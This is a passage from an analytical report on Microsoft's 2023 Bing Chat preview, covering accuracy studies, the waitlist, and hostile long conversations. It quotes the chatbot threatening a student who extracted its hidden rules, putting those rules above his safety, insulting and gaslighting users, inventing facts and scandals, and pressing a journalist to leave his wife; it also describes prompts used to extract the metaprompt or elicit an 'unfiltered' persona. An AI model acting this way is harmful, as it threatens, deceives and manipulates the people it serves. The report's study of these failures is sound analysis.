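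Microsoft replied that it had studied Brereton's findings and expected the system to make mistakes during the preview. That is reasonable for a test version, but Brereton described the demonstration as pre-recorded. If it was, Microsoft's staff had time to check a few numbers against a public document before showing them to the press.

### What Microsoft changed

In its post about the first week, Microsoft said it planned to send the model four times as much search data for questions with direct factual answers, "such as numbers from financial reports". Ribas repeated the plan about two weeks into the preview. When Microsoft described grounding in April, it did not mention the increase or any effect on accuracy.

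More text would help if Bing had been cutting out the passage that contained the answer, because a model that isn't given a company's cash figure may make up a plausible one. But more text would not necessarily stop a model from confusing adjusted and unadjusted figures, and a longer extract from a financial report contains more numbers to confuse.

On 28 February, Parakhin announced an update with "reduced instances of hallucination in answers", as quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft rolls out Bing Chat v96 with less "hallucination in answers"*. The announcement included no figures. The update also reduced how often Bing refused to reply for no clear reason. These two aims can conflict, because a chatbot can avoid making things up by refusing to answer.

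At about the same time, Microsoft let users choose between three styles of answer. It described Precise answers as shorter and more focused on search, and Creative ones as longer and more descriptive, with Balanced in between. Parakhin wrote on Twitter, in a reply quoted by OnMSFT, that the styles used different prompts and "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so their training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, differed too.

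Offering a choice of styles makes sense, because users may want invention in a bedtime story but not in a summary of company accounts. As a safeguard, though, it depended on users knowing which questions were risky and changing the setting before they asked. Balanced was the default, according to The Statesman, so users who didn't change the setting got a compromise between accuracy and creativity, even when asking about a medicine.

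### What outside tests found in 2023

Researchers at Stanford University tested whether the links in answers from four AI search engines, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, supported the sentences next to them. Their paper, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, first appeared in April 2023. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the researchers used a varied set of questions, including some that people had typed into Google, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge the answers.

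The workers rated how fluent and useful each answer seemed, and the researchers calculated two further measures from their judgements:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that the links fully support. Bing Chat scored 58.7%.
- Citation precision is the share of links that support the statement they accompany. Bing Chat scored 89.5%, against an average of 74.5% for the four engines.

In an answer with ten statements and ten links, about nine links would support the sentence beside them, but the links would fully support only about six statements. Bing Chat's links were better than its rivals'. The greater weakness was in the other four or so statements, which would have no link or only partial support.

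Not all of those statements were false, or even ungrounded by Microsoft's definition. The chatbot might have taken a correct statement from its training text, or from a search result it didn't link to. A linked page could also fully support a statement and be wrong. The study measured whether users could verify statements using the links, and they could not fully verify two in five.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, and AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, checked whether Bing Chat's answers were true. Their report, *Generative AI and elections* (2023), covered the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. Political scientists and journalists helped write questions that voters might ask about candidates, polls and how to vote. From late August to early October, automated browsers put 867 of the questions to the chatbot,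 many of them repeatedly, and collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen people assessed 1,374 of these.

They found factual errors in 420 answers (31%) and judged 416 (30%) entirely accurate. The other 538 (39%) were evasive, which could mean that Bing refused, answered a different question or added a disclaimer. Half of the non-evasive answers contained an error.

| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With errors | Errors among non-evasive answers |
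|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |

French speakers got fewer wrong answers than German speakers, but only because Bing avoided more of their questions. When it did answer, it was about as unreliable in French as in German and twice as unreliable as in English. The choice of questions may explain part of the gap with English, since the researchers asked in French only about Switzerland, where Bing struggled to match candidates with their regions and parties.

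Some errors seemed to come from outdated information. In Hesse, Bing often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate, although he had left politics more than a year before. The chatbot may have found an old page, or relied on its training text instead of a newer page. In other cases Bing misreported a correct source. Poll numbers often differed from those on the linked page, and Bing sometimes put the parties in a different order. On 12 September, for example, it gave the Free Voters, a Bavarian party, 4% when polls put them at 12% to 17%, according to AlgorithmWatch's *New research*. Bing also invented scandals about candidates, and sometimes attributed them to real sources.

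The researchers asked Bing 13 times who was running in the Hesse election. It named an outdated candidate on 21 August, gave the right names three days later, and made the same kind of mistake again a week after that, so a user who got a correct answer had little reason to expect another. Bing was right about one time in five, although the correct list was online throughout.

The study had limits. An answer counted as an error even if it had only one wrong name in a long list, and most answers had only one assessor. The researchers did not compare Bing Chat with an ordinary search, which might also have turned up old candidate lists. They used the Balanced setting, so the error rate for Precise could have been lower. Microsoft made the same point about Precise after seeing the early results and recommended that setting for sensitive topics, but it kept Balanced as the default.

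Microsoft also said it had corrected some of the answers. About a month later, the researchers repeated the questions they had shown the company, added 14 that it had not seen, and found that little had changed. Correcting individual answers would not have been enough anyway, because the same question could produce a different mistake the next day.

### Have later chatbots done better?

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants, including Copilot, answered questions about the news. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers and problems with sources in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). These figures combine all the assistants, so they don't measure Copilot alone. The questions and standards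 also differed from those in the election study, so comparing the two would not show whether Microsoft's chatbot had improved. But the EBU results show that problems with sources were still common in AI assistants' answers more than two years after Microsoft had promoted grounding as its remedy.

A test in August 2026 was more favourable to chatbots. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The two organisations put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots handled them better, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search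 engines*, reported that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

Questions like these are hard for a search engine because a search for a false story tends to find the pages that spread it. A chatbot that compares several pages can point out the false premise and so protect the user from a bad source, which a list of links does not do. This gives some support to Microsoft's original idea of combining search with a chatbot. But the test covered only one kind of falsehood, and a chatbot that recognises well-known propaganda may still get a local candidate's name wrong.

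An answer can also be misleading even if every statement in it is accurate. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, described chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent credibility to conspiracy theories. Tying answers to search results does little to prevent this, because each sentence may have a supporting source.

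### Did the links lead users to check?

Microsoft relied on users to follow the links and catch errors that grounding missed. After the first week, it reported that users gave the citations good marks and that 71% gave the AI answers a thumbs up. But it did not report how many clicked on a link, and people can like having sources without opening them. A thumbs up may also reflect how convincing an answer sounds.

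Later evidence about ChatGPT, a rival, suggests that most people don't check the sources. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Bing's users in 2023 may have behaved differently, since the product was new and looked more like a search engine.

The launch demonstration offers a little evidence on the same question. Gap's results were public and Mehdi had just visited the company's site, but the errors got little attention until Brereton posted about them. He had not set out to look for mistakes, and told CNBC that he found them while writing a comparison of Microsoft's and Google's presentations.

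A link can also make a false claim more believable. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found that Bing often attributed errors to news outlets that had reported the facts correctly. A voter who trusted one of those outlets might have believed the false claim without opening the page.

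## Who was let in, and did the waitlist work as a safeguard?

Microsoft admitted more than a million people to the new Bing in 15 days, from a waitlist of several million. Many applicants were still waiting when the chatbot began insulting people, so the waitlist probably prevented some harm. But Microsoft sped up admissions within days of limiting chat length, and it let people move up the queue by adopting its other products.

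### Why release a product in stages

A fault does less damage when a product has few users, and the company has time to repair it before more people arrive. The expected number of harmful conversations in a week is:

harmful conversations = users × conversations per user × share that go wrong

A waitlist reduces the number of users, while filters and hidden instructions are meant to reduce the share of conversations that go wrong.

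In April 2023, Microsoft wrote that limiting access let it discover how people used and misused the chatbot, and try to deal with problems "before broader release". In its guide for early users, Microsoft also said the preview was meant to "optimize capacity". Every reply from a large language model takes computing power, so a company might need a waitlist even for a harmless chatbot.

If a preview is too small, however, rare faults may not appear in it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 turns hostile and each user has five conversations a week. These figures are invented, but they show how the number of users affects both the harm and the chance of discovering it:

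| Users | Conversations a week | Expected hostile conversations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 50 | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 500 | Nearly 100% |

If one in ten people who have a hostile conversation report it, 10,000 users would produce at least one report in only 39% of weeks, but 100,000 users would produce about five reports a week. A preview of 100,000 people would therefore be large enough to find this fault, and would cause a tenth of the harm of a preview of a million. The larger preview would mainly help find rarer faults.

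### From waitlist to open preview

At launch, anyone could try a few sample queries on Bing's website and join the waitlist for the full version, which worked only on desktop computers. Microsoft announced plans to expand the preview to millions of people "in the coming weeks" before it knew what the first users' experience would be.

More than a million people joined the waitlist in 48 hours, according to Search Engine Land's *Over one million people signed up to try the new AI-powered Bing*. Access then widened in stages:

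| Date in 2023 | Who could use the chatbot |
|---|---|
| 7 February | A limited group, on desktop computers |
| About 14 February | Testers in 169 countries, with "multiple millions" of people waiting |
| 22 February | More than a million people, now also on phones and in Skype |
| Mid-March | Some people as soon as they signed up |
| 4 May | Almost anyone with a personal Microsoft account |
| July | Some users of the Chrome and Safari browsers, as well as Edge |

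Adding Bing to Skype, Microsoft's calling and messaging service, weakened the waitlist. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023), a preview member could add Bing to a group chat, where everyone would see its answers. One admitted user could therefore expose a whole family to the chatbot, including relatives who had never joined the waitlist.

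In mid-March, some people who joined the waitlist began getting in immediately. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was running tests that "may accelerate access" and that the preview was continuing. Microsoft dropped the waitlist on 4 May and renamed the limited preview an "Open Preview". The restriction to Microsoft's own browser lasted longer. Morris (2023) reported on 25 July that Bing Chat had begun to work in Chrome and Safari, but only for some people.

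### Accounts and age limits

Users needed a personal Microsoft account. Employer and school accounts did not qualify, according to *Microsoft's new Bing AI chatbot could be coming to the enterprise, too* (Foley, 2023). Requiring sign-in deterred abuse, helped Microsoft act against it, and let the company turn people away before they got in. OnMSFT reported that Michael Schechter, Bing's vice president for growth, told one person who could not join the waitlist that Microsoft might have flagged their account as suspicious.

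While the waitlist was in place, a banned user who opened a new account presumably had to join it again, but after 4 May a new account was enough to regain access. By February 2024, people could also try a limited version without signing in, although Microsoft still required an account for the full version.

Sign-in mainly guarded against misuse by users. It could deter someone from asking for help with a crime, but it did not protect users from a chatbot that insulted them without good reason. Accounts did, however, let users view, export and delete their stored conversations through Microsoft's privacy dashboard.

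Microsoft did not allow child accounts to sign up while it studied how children of different ages would experience the chatbot. These were accounts that needed a parent's consent under local law, which in the United States meant accounts for users under 13. Teenagers above the local age limit could join. Their parents could choose to view their search and browsing history and set the level of Bing's SafeSearch filter, but neither control would prevent the chatbot from telling a teenager that it loved them.

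The age limit applied to accounts, so it could not stop a child from using a parent's account. In its post of 22 February, Microsoft praised a father who had used the new Bing with his son to write science fiction stories and design a video game. A parent's supervision is a reasonable safeguard, but Microsoft could not tell from the account whether the parent was still there.

### Moving up the queue

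A week after the launch, Mehdi said Microsoft was giving priority to people who had made Bing their default search engine and Edge their default browser, and had installed the Bing phone app. His statement is reproduced in Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet*. Windows Central's *How to sign up for the new Bing powered by ChatGPT* describes a button on the sign-up page, labelled "Access the new Bing faster", that led to instructions for doing these things. Microsoft did not specify how much faster access would be.

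Mehdi said this would "optimize the initial experience". That is partly plausible, because the chatbot worked only in Edge and people who already used the browser would have less trouble with it. The explanation fits the phone app less well, because the app did not include the chatbot until 22 February, so installing it could not have helped anyone test the chatbot in the first two weeks. It did help Microsoft, which wanted more people to use its apps. Thurrott's *Oh, Bing* objected that the change of default settings was designed to increase use of Microsoft's online services.

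The waitlist was therefore a marketing tool as well as a safeguard. A company can limit numbers for safety and still choose whom to admit for commercial reasons. But admitting people this way affected what Microsoft could learn, because those who would change their browser to get a chatbot sooner are probably keener on new technology than the average person and may use the chatbot differently.

When Microsoft tested new features on part of its audience, it avoided this problem by choosing the accounts at random, because "otherwise we would introduce biases", Parakhin wrote in June 2023, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023). It used a random draw for the waitlist at least once, in March, when it offered immediate access to 100 people who had replied to a post with the first question they would ask. That draw was a promotion, and it was far too small to correct any bias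 among a million users.

Microsoft's priorities also took no account of who might be most at risk, since it could not tell from default browser settings whether an adult was in distress. An AI expert quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI expert sounds alarm on Bing ChatGPT* worried about the effect of persuasive chatbots on children and on unstable or easily influenced people.

### Did it limit the damage?

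Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many people had access when the failures appeared. Windows Central's *New Bing with ChatGPT rolls out to wave of early testers* said it was unclear how many people were in the first wave, and after a week Microsoft referred only to "a select set of people" in 169 countries. The total had passed one million by 22 February, so it was probably lower when the company limited chats on 17 February.

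Several million people had applied by then. If three million had applied and half a million had access, the waitlist would have cut the number of people at risk by more than 80%. That is a substantial benefit, even if the preview was still much larger than needed to find the problem.

Microsoft changed the product quickly, releasing small updates every day and larger ones every week, and it limited chats ten days after the launch. Smith told CBS News in *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that engineers had fixed the problem "in 24 hours". This fits the time between the coverage of Roose's column on 16 February and the new limits, but Microsoft had already written in a blog post on 15 February that long chats could go wrong, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft to limit length of Bing chatbot conversations* (2023).

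There is no public sign that Microsoft slowed admissions while it dealt with the failures. In the same interview, Smith compared the company's approach to driving, where "as you hit new challenges, you slow down", add safety features and then speed up again. Microsoft did restrict how long each person could chat, but GeekWire reported that it relaxed those limits slightly on 21 February. The next day, Microsoft brought the chatbot to phones. O'Brien (2023) pointed out in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I* that the phone launch came less than a week after the major fixes and would give Microsoft an advantage over Google.

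Admissions then accelerated. Schechter reported a record number of approvals on Friday 24 February and expected to beat it on Saturday. On Monday he wrote that the company's systems were "holding up well", which meant "we keep pushing the 'approve' button", according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft continues to approve “lots” of Bing waitlist requests* (2023). He seems to have meant that the servers were coping. Microsoft may also have checked the chatbot's behaviour, but in its April account it did not name a defect rate, or any other safety condition, that the chatbot had to meet before more people could join.

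Adding users after a fix can be reasonable if the fix makes harmful chats rare enough to offset the extra use. In Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge*, a post about the first month, Mehdi reported more than 45 million chats, or about 1.5 million a day. By 4 May the total had passed half a billion, which means an average of nearly 8 million a day over the two months in between, about five times the earlier rate. The share of chats that went wrong would have had to fall by about 80% to keep the daily number of harmful chats from rising. The limits may have achieved that for hostile replies in long conversations, but they would have done much less about factual errors, which could appear in the first answer.

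### Were the users unpaid testers?

Microsoft openly tested the chatbot on its users. In its guide, it asked them to report bugs and unsafe results, and it gave them buttons for rating replies. After the first week, it wrote that it had to build the product "in the open with the community". According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but a user in India had already posted a complaint about similar abuse from an earlier version in November 2022. In May, Microsoft described learning in the open as "part of a responsible approach".

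Mehdi also told NPR that the failures were rare, "literally a handful of examples" among the million people who had tested Bing by then. But the number of published examples doesn't show how many conversations turned hostile, because most people don't publish their chats. Microsoft reported an average of about three chats per session, so the 45 million chats in the first month took place over about 15 million sessions. If one session in 10,000 turned hostile, there would have been 1,500 hostile sessions, and the public might still have heard about only a handful of them.

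Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told NPR that this was "not a responsible way to release a product" that would interact with so many people. He accepted that a company that tried to anticipate every interaction might lose to its competitors, and thought it very unclear where to draw the line. The Wall Street Journal reported that advocates of ethical AI called Microsoft and OpenAI's "global experiment" downright dangerous.

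The users had at least volunteered. Microsoft told them they were joining a preview and might see inaccurate or offensive content, but they had little reason to expect that a search engine would threaten them. The relatives in a Skype group had not volunteered, and neither had people the chatbot might write something false about.

Gebru, the former Google researcher, pointed out in the CBS report that much of the technology industry, unlike drug companies, doesn't have to run trials and disclose side effects. A phased release, like a drug trial, begins with a limited number of people, but a drug company normally has to show regulators the results of one phase before it gives the drug to a larger group. Microsoft decided for itself when to expand, and it had commercial reasons to do so quickly. Smith told CBS that he didn't think the company had introduced the chatbot too soon, but that he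 would probably support a regulator for digital technology.

Microsoft could have paid more people to test the chatbot first. If one conversation in 10,000 turns hostile, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a hostile one. At ten minutes each, those would take 5,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $20 an hour. That is tiny compared with the $2 billion a year Microsoft expected from each percentage point of the search market. But paid testers would still have missed some of what a million strangers would try.

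## What went wrong in long conversations, and why did Microsoft limit their length?

In the first ten days of the preview, Bing Chat insulted a user who had corrected it, threatened a student and tried to persuade a married journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft blamed long conversations, and on 17 February 2023 it limited each conversation to five turns. That limit would have ended the journalist's chat long before the chatbot declared its love for him, but it would not have prevented the threat to the student, which came in reply to a single message.

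### The conversations

On 12 February, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where *Avatar* was showing. The chatbot answered that the new film would not come out until December 2022, and then correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot insisted it was still 2022 and suggested the user's phone had the wrong settings or a virus.

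Willison quotes or describes 12 of the user's messages. In reply to the eighth, the chatbot wrote, "You are wasting my time and yours." After the tenth, it wrote that the user had not been "a good user", and after the twelfth it told the user to apologise, stop arguing or come back with "a better attitude". The user had not insulted it and had just asked how to help it believe them. Willison thought the exchange looked like a prank but was probably genuine, because it resembled what other people were reporting.

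The model's outdated knowledge explains the original mistake, but not the hostility. According to the extracted metaprompt, the model's own knowledge stopped at some point in 2021, when anything written about the film would have described it as upcoming.

Another Reddit user, yaosio, asked the chatbot whether it could remember their previous session. It said yes and offered to repeat the conversation, but produced an empty box. When yaosio pointed this out, the chatbot wrote that it seemed to have lost some of its memory and did not know how to fix this. Yaosio then said it was designed that way, and it replied with a long series of questions, including "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Yaosio sent five messages in the exchange.

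By 15 February, the chatbot had threatened Marvin von Hagen, one of the students who had published its hidden rules. He asked what it knew about him, what its honest opinion of him was, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched for his name and found his posts. It called him a potential threat and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." It wrote that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and said it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

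Kevin Roose talked with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February. The conversation lasted about two hours and ran to about 10,000 words, according to The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023). The full transcript, published with Roose's *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), contains 61 messages from him. The first 14 were mostly friendly questions about the chatbot's rules, abilities and worries. In the fifteenth he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and in the sixteenth he asked the chatbot to speak as its shadow self and be as unfiltered as possible. It replied with a list of wishes that included "I want to be alive."

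Later, the chatbot made up three employees, Alice, Bob and Carol, with surnames and funny stories about each. When Roose said he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it claimed they used false names to protect themselves. In reply to his forty-fourth message, it told him its name was Sydney and it was in love with him. He tried to talk about films and programming languages, but it brought each answer back to love. When he said he and his wife had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, it told him the dinner had been boring and he and his wife did not love each other.

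The Associated Press reporter's argument with the chatbot followed on 15 February. It began when the chatbot complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes. The chatbot also mocked the reporter's appearance and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s, according to the Associated Press story *Is Bing too belligerent?* The story calls the conversation long but does not give the number of messages. It also says the chatbot could become defensive after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes.

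A Washington Post reporter interviewed the chatbot soon after Kevin Roose's column appeared on 16 February. The transcript, in The Washington Post's *The new Bing told our reporter it ‘can feel or think things’* (2023), has 26 messages from the reporter, and the chatbot replied politely to the first 13. The reporter then asked what it thought of Roose. The chatbot ran a search, praised his work and objected that he had published a private conversation. Two messages later, the reporter admitted to being a journalist too, and the chatbot wrote that this made it feel "betrayed and angry". It then claimed that it had emotions and was not "a machine or a tool".

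### Microsoft's diagnosis

Microsoft first explained the problem on 15 February, the day before Roose's column came out. It wrote that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in its intended tone. The likely causes, it said, were that a very long chat could "confuse the model on what questions it is answering" and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would not come across it.

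Scott, the chief technology officer, gave Roose a similar explanation the same day. He said that the chat's length and wide range of subjects might have contributed to the odd replies, and that teasing a model "down a hallucinatory path" took it further and further from reality. He did not know why Bing had declared its love for Roose. By April, Microsoft was calling the problem conversational drift and still attributed it to "very long chat sessions".

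The figure of 15 questions closely fits two of the published conversations, since Roose and the Post reporter both got their first strongly emotional reply to message 16. But both messages invited such a reply. Roose asked for an unfiltered account of hidden desires, and the reporter revealed something that a person in the chatbot's position might resent. Either message could probably have had a similar effect earlier in the chat. The figure fits the other conversations badly. The *Avatar* quarrel turned nasty after about eight messages, yaosio's chat went wrong after three, and von Hagen's went wrong after one.

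Roose's transcript also shows little sign that the model had lost track of the question. When he wrote that he liked it as a chatbot but "this is pretty weird", it answered that "this is pretty normal", reusing most of his sentence. The reply was bizarre, but it did respond to his latest message. Microsoft may have seen the model get confused in conversations that nobody published.

Copying the user's tone explains more of the chatbot's behavior, but not all of it. Roose described the declaration of love as coming "out of nowhere", but he had earlier asked the chatbot whether they could be friends, and two messages before the declaration he had written, "i trust you and i like you!" A warmer reply was a natural continuation. Roose then said that he was uncomfortable, that he was happily married and that he wanted to talk about something else, but the chatbot's tone did not change. Curious_Evolver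 stayed polite and still received an ultimatum. If the model had only been copying its users, both conversations should have calmed down.

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the Associated Press that it was disingenuous to present the chatbot's failures as a matter of tone. He said the chatbot sometimes defamed people, could suggest that users harm others and could leave users deeply disturbed.

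### How a conversation can outweigh the instructions

Microsoft's diagnosis has a sound basis in how the chatbot worked. The model received the metaprompt and the recent conversation with every message. The metaprompt stayed roughly the same length while the conversation grew, so its instructions made up less and less of the model's input.

Roose's chat gives an idea of the scale. The extracted metaprompt is about 750 words long. His conversation averaged 164 words per turn, counting both sides. If the model received all of the earlier conversation, and search results and the newest message are left out, the metaprompt's share of the input before reply number *n* was:

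share = 750 ÷ (750 + 164 × (*n* − 1))

| Reply | Words of earlier conversation | Metaprompt's share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 100% |
| 5th | 656 | 53% |
| 15th | 2,296 | 25% |
| 30th | 4,756 | 14% |
| 61st | 9,840 | 7% |

Search results would lower all of these shares, and a share of the words does not measure influence. The table only shows why rules that work well in the second reply may work less well in the fiftieth.

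Roose wrote only about 1,300 of the 10,000 words in the conversation, so by the second hour the model was mainly continuing from its own earlier replies. Each odd reply made similar ones more likely. For example, the chatbot ended 13 replies in a row with the same three questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" This is the repetition that Microsoft described, and it can arise even if the model correctly identifies which question it is answering.

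A big enough change of subject could interrupt the pattern. In his fifty-ninth message, Roose asked the chatbot to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake. It searched the web and gave sensible advice about handles and materials, without mentioning love. This time the model had fresh search results and a question with an obvious kind of answer. But the earlier conversation was still in its input, and two messages later the chatbot wrote that it just wanted to love him and be loved by him.

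Asking the chatbot to forget a conversation did not work, because the request only added another line to it. When the Post reporter suggested starting over, the chatbot agreed, then immediately demanded to know whether it had given permission for a story. Opening a new chat did clear the history. When asked for comment the day after its argument with the Associated Press, the chatbot wrote that it did not recall any such conversation and apologised in case it had happened.

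However, as more people wrote about Bing's behaviour, a web search could bring old quarrels into a new chat. The chatbot's complaint about Roose and its threat to von Hagen both drew on pages it had found through a search. When another user gave it a link to Willison's post about the *Avatar* quarrel, it replied that the article was fictional and that Willison had made up the conversation.

Willison suggested a more drastic version of the same mechanism. In a long chat, the rules might have "scrolled out" of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Microsoft's April account suggests otherwise, because it lists the metaprompt among the inputs for each message and refers only to "recent" conversation history. If Bing had to drop something, it probably dropped old messages and kept the rules.

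Roose's transcript supports that reading. In its fortieth reply, the chatbot described harmful content in almost the same words as one of its safety rules. In its forty-fourth, in which it declared its love, it used the phrase "informative, visual, logical and actionable", which comes from the metaprompt and had not appeared earlier in the chat. The model may have learned these phrases in training, but the simpler explanation is that the rules were still in its input. If so, they did not control what it wrote even though they were present throughout the second hour.

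### Was the cause length or training?

People sometimes had long conversations with ChatGPT too, and it was far less likely to insult them, so length alone probably doesn't explain Bing's behavior. Narayanan found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had decided to remove the guardrails that OpenAI had built. However, Bing ran on a newer model than ChatGPT did at the time, so Microsoft may have failed to build equivalent guardrails rather than removed existing ones.

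Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on written rules instead of training with human feedback, which would help explain the reply to von Hagen. His message opened the conversation, so there was no long history to weaken the metaprompt's effect, only search results. In one sense the chatbot followed the metaprompt closely. It restated several of the rules, including the one that called them confidential and permanent, and gave them as its reason for putting his safety second. Giving the instructions more weight might have made that reply worse. Training the model to respond calmly to a challenge would have had a better chance of improving it.

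Some evidence suggests that Microsoft did not skip training. A comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cites a roughly 1,100-word account of the chatbot's training that Sarah Bird gave at the launch event. Parakhin also mentioned such training when he described the three answer styles, but he was writing after the failures. The LessWrong comment also repeats an anonymous claim that the model was not GPT-4 and that Microsoft had rushed it out. The model turned out to be GPT-4, so the claim that it was rushed needs a more reliable source.

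Another explanation is that the topics users raised shaped the model's replies. McGregor compared the model to an improvising actor who accepts whatever scene a partner proposes, and Roose had asked it about its darkest wishes. Roose wondered whether the model had drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or whether his own questions had prompted its replies.

The subject of the conversation is a better guide than its length to when the published chats went wrong. In all of them, the trouble began when the conversation turned to the chatbot's own mistakes, memory, rules or press coverage. A model trained on many stories about resentful machines has plenty of material for a hostile or tragic reply to questions about itself. Twenty turns of holiday planning would have given it much less material for such a reply.

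This pattern may partly reflect which chats were published. People rarely post long, dull chats, and journalists asked the chatbot about itself because its behaviour was already news. The handful of published conversations cannot show how often long or short chats went wrong, but they do show that some short ones did.

These explanations are compatible. Weak training could leave the model prone to emotional replies, a question about itself could set one off, and the growing history could then keep it going. If that is right, a limit on length does something quite specific. Suppose that each reply has a 1% chance of starting a hostile streak, and that every later reply in the same chat is then hostile too. These figures are invented. The expected number of hostile replies in a chat of *N* turns is the sum of the chances that a streak has begun by each turn:

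expected hostile replies = (1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99ᴺ)

This comes to about 4.2 hostile replies in one chat of 30 turns, compared with about 0.9 in total across six chats of five turns. Splitting the same 30 messages into shorter chats removes almost 80% of the hostile replies because each new chat ends any streak. The chance of seeing at least one hostile reply is 26% either way, so on these assumptions a cap shortens hostile streaks without making them less likely to start.

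### The limits on turns

On 15 February, Microsoft had said only that it might add a tool for refreshing the conversation. Two days later it limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and they could not switch these limits off. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input.

Microsoft said the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports that, according to the company, 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

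Even these small percentages represented many people. Out of every 100,000 conversations, about 10,000 would have had 15 or more messages and about 1,000 would have had 50 or more. Microsoft did not explain whether "messages" included Bing's replies. Even if it counted the replies, 15 messages would mean at least seven full turns, so a limit of five turns would have cut short at least one conversation in ten.

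Microsoft gave no separate reason for the daily limit. The limit did not make any single chat shorter, since a user could hold ten chats of five turns one after another. It may have been meant to save computing power, or to keep people from spending hours with the chatbot. In its next post, Microsoft promised that ordinary Bing searches would no longer count toward the limit, which suggests that they had counted at first.

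Microsoft published that post on 21 February and raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. It now described the original problem as "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* listed a broader range of failures behind the caps, from gaslighting to accidental racism. A limit on turns would do little to prevent racist remarks, since they can appear in a first reply.

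Microsoft then raised the limits several more times. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* dates the increase to 100 turns a day to 24 February, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported Parakhin's confirmation of the eight-turn session limit on 4 March. A fault then briefly returned the limit to six, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), before Mehdi announced a limit of ten on 8 March. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* covered the increase in mid-March, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) covered the one at the end of the month. Search Engine Land's *Bing Chat increases chat turns, adds visuals to travel queries* reported that when the limit reached 30, it also applied to old chats, so people could reopen conversations that Bing had cut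 off.

The last column of the table lists replies from the published conversations that would have fit within each new limit. For the *Avatar* quarrel, the count includes only the messages that Willison mentions.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day | Replies that would newly fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | The threat to von Hagen (1st), "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" (5th) |
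| 21 February | 6 | 60 | None |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | None |
| About 4 March | 8 | 100 | "You are wasting my time and yours" (8th) |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | The complaint that the user had not been good (10th) |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | The demand for an apology (12th) |
| End of March | 20 | 200 | "I want to be alive" and "betrayed and angry" (both 16th) |
| By September | 30 | 300 | The accusation that Roose was "pushy or manipulative" (27th) |

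The original limit would have prevented the worst of the *Avatar* quarrel and everything alarming in the Roose and Post conversations. By the end of March, the only famous reply the limit would still have prevented was the declaration of love. Users could also have chats of more than 15 questions again, the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. If the chatbot was behaving better by then, the cap can't have been the main reason.

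### What else changed in February

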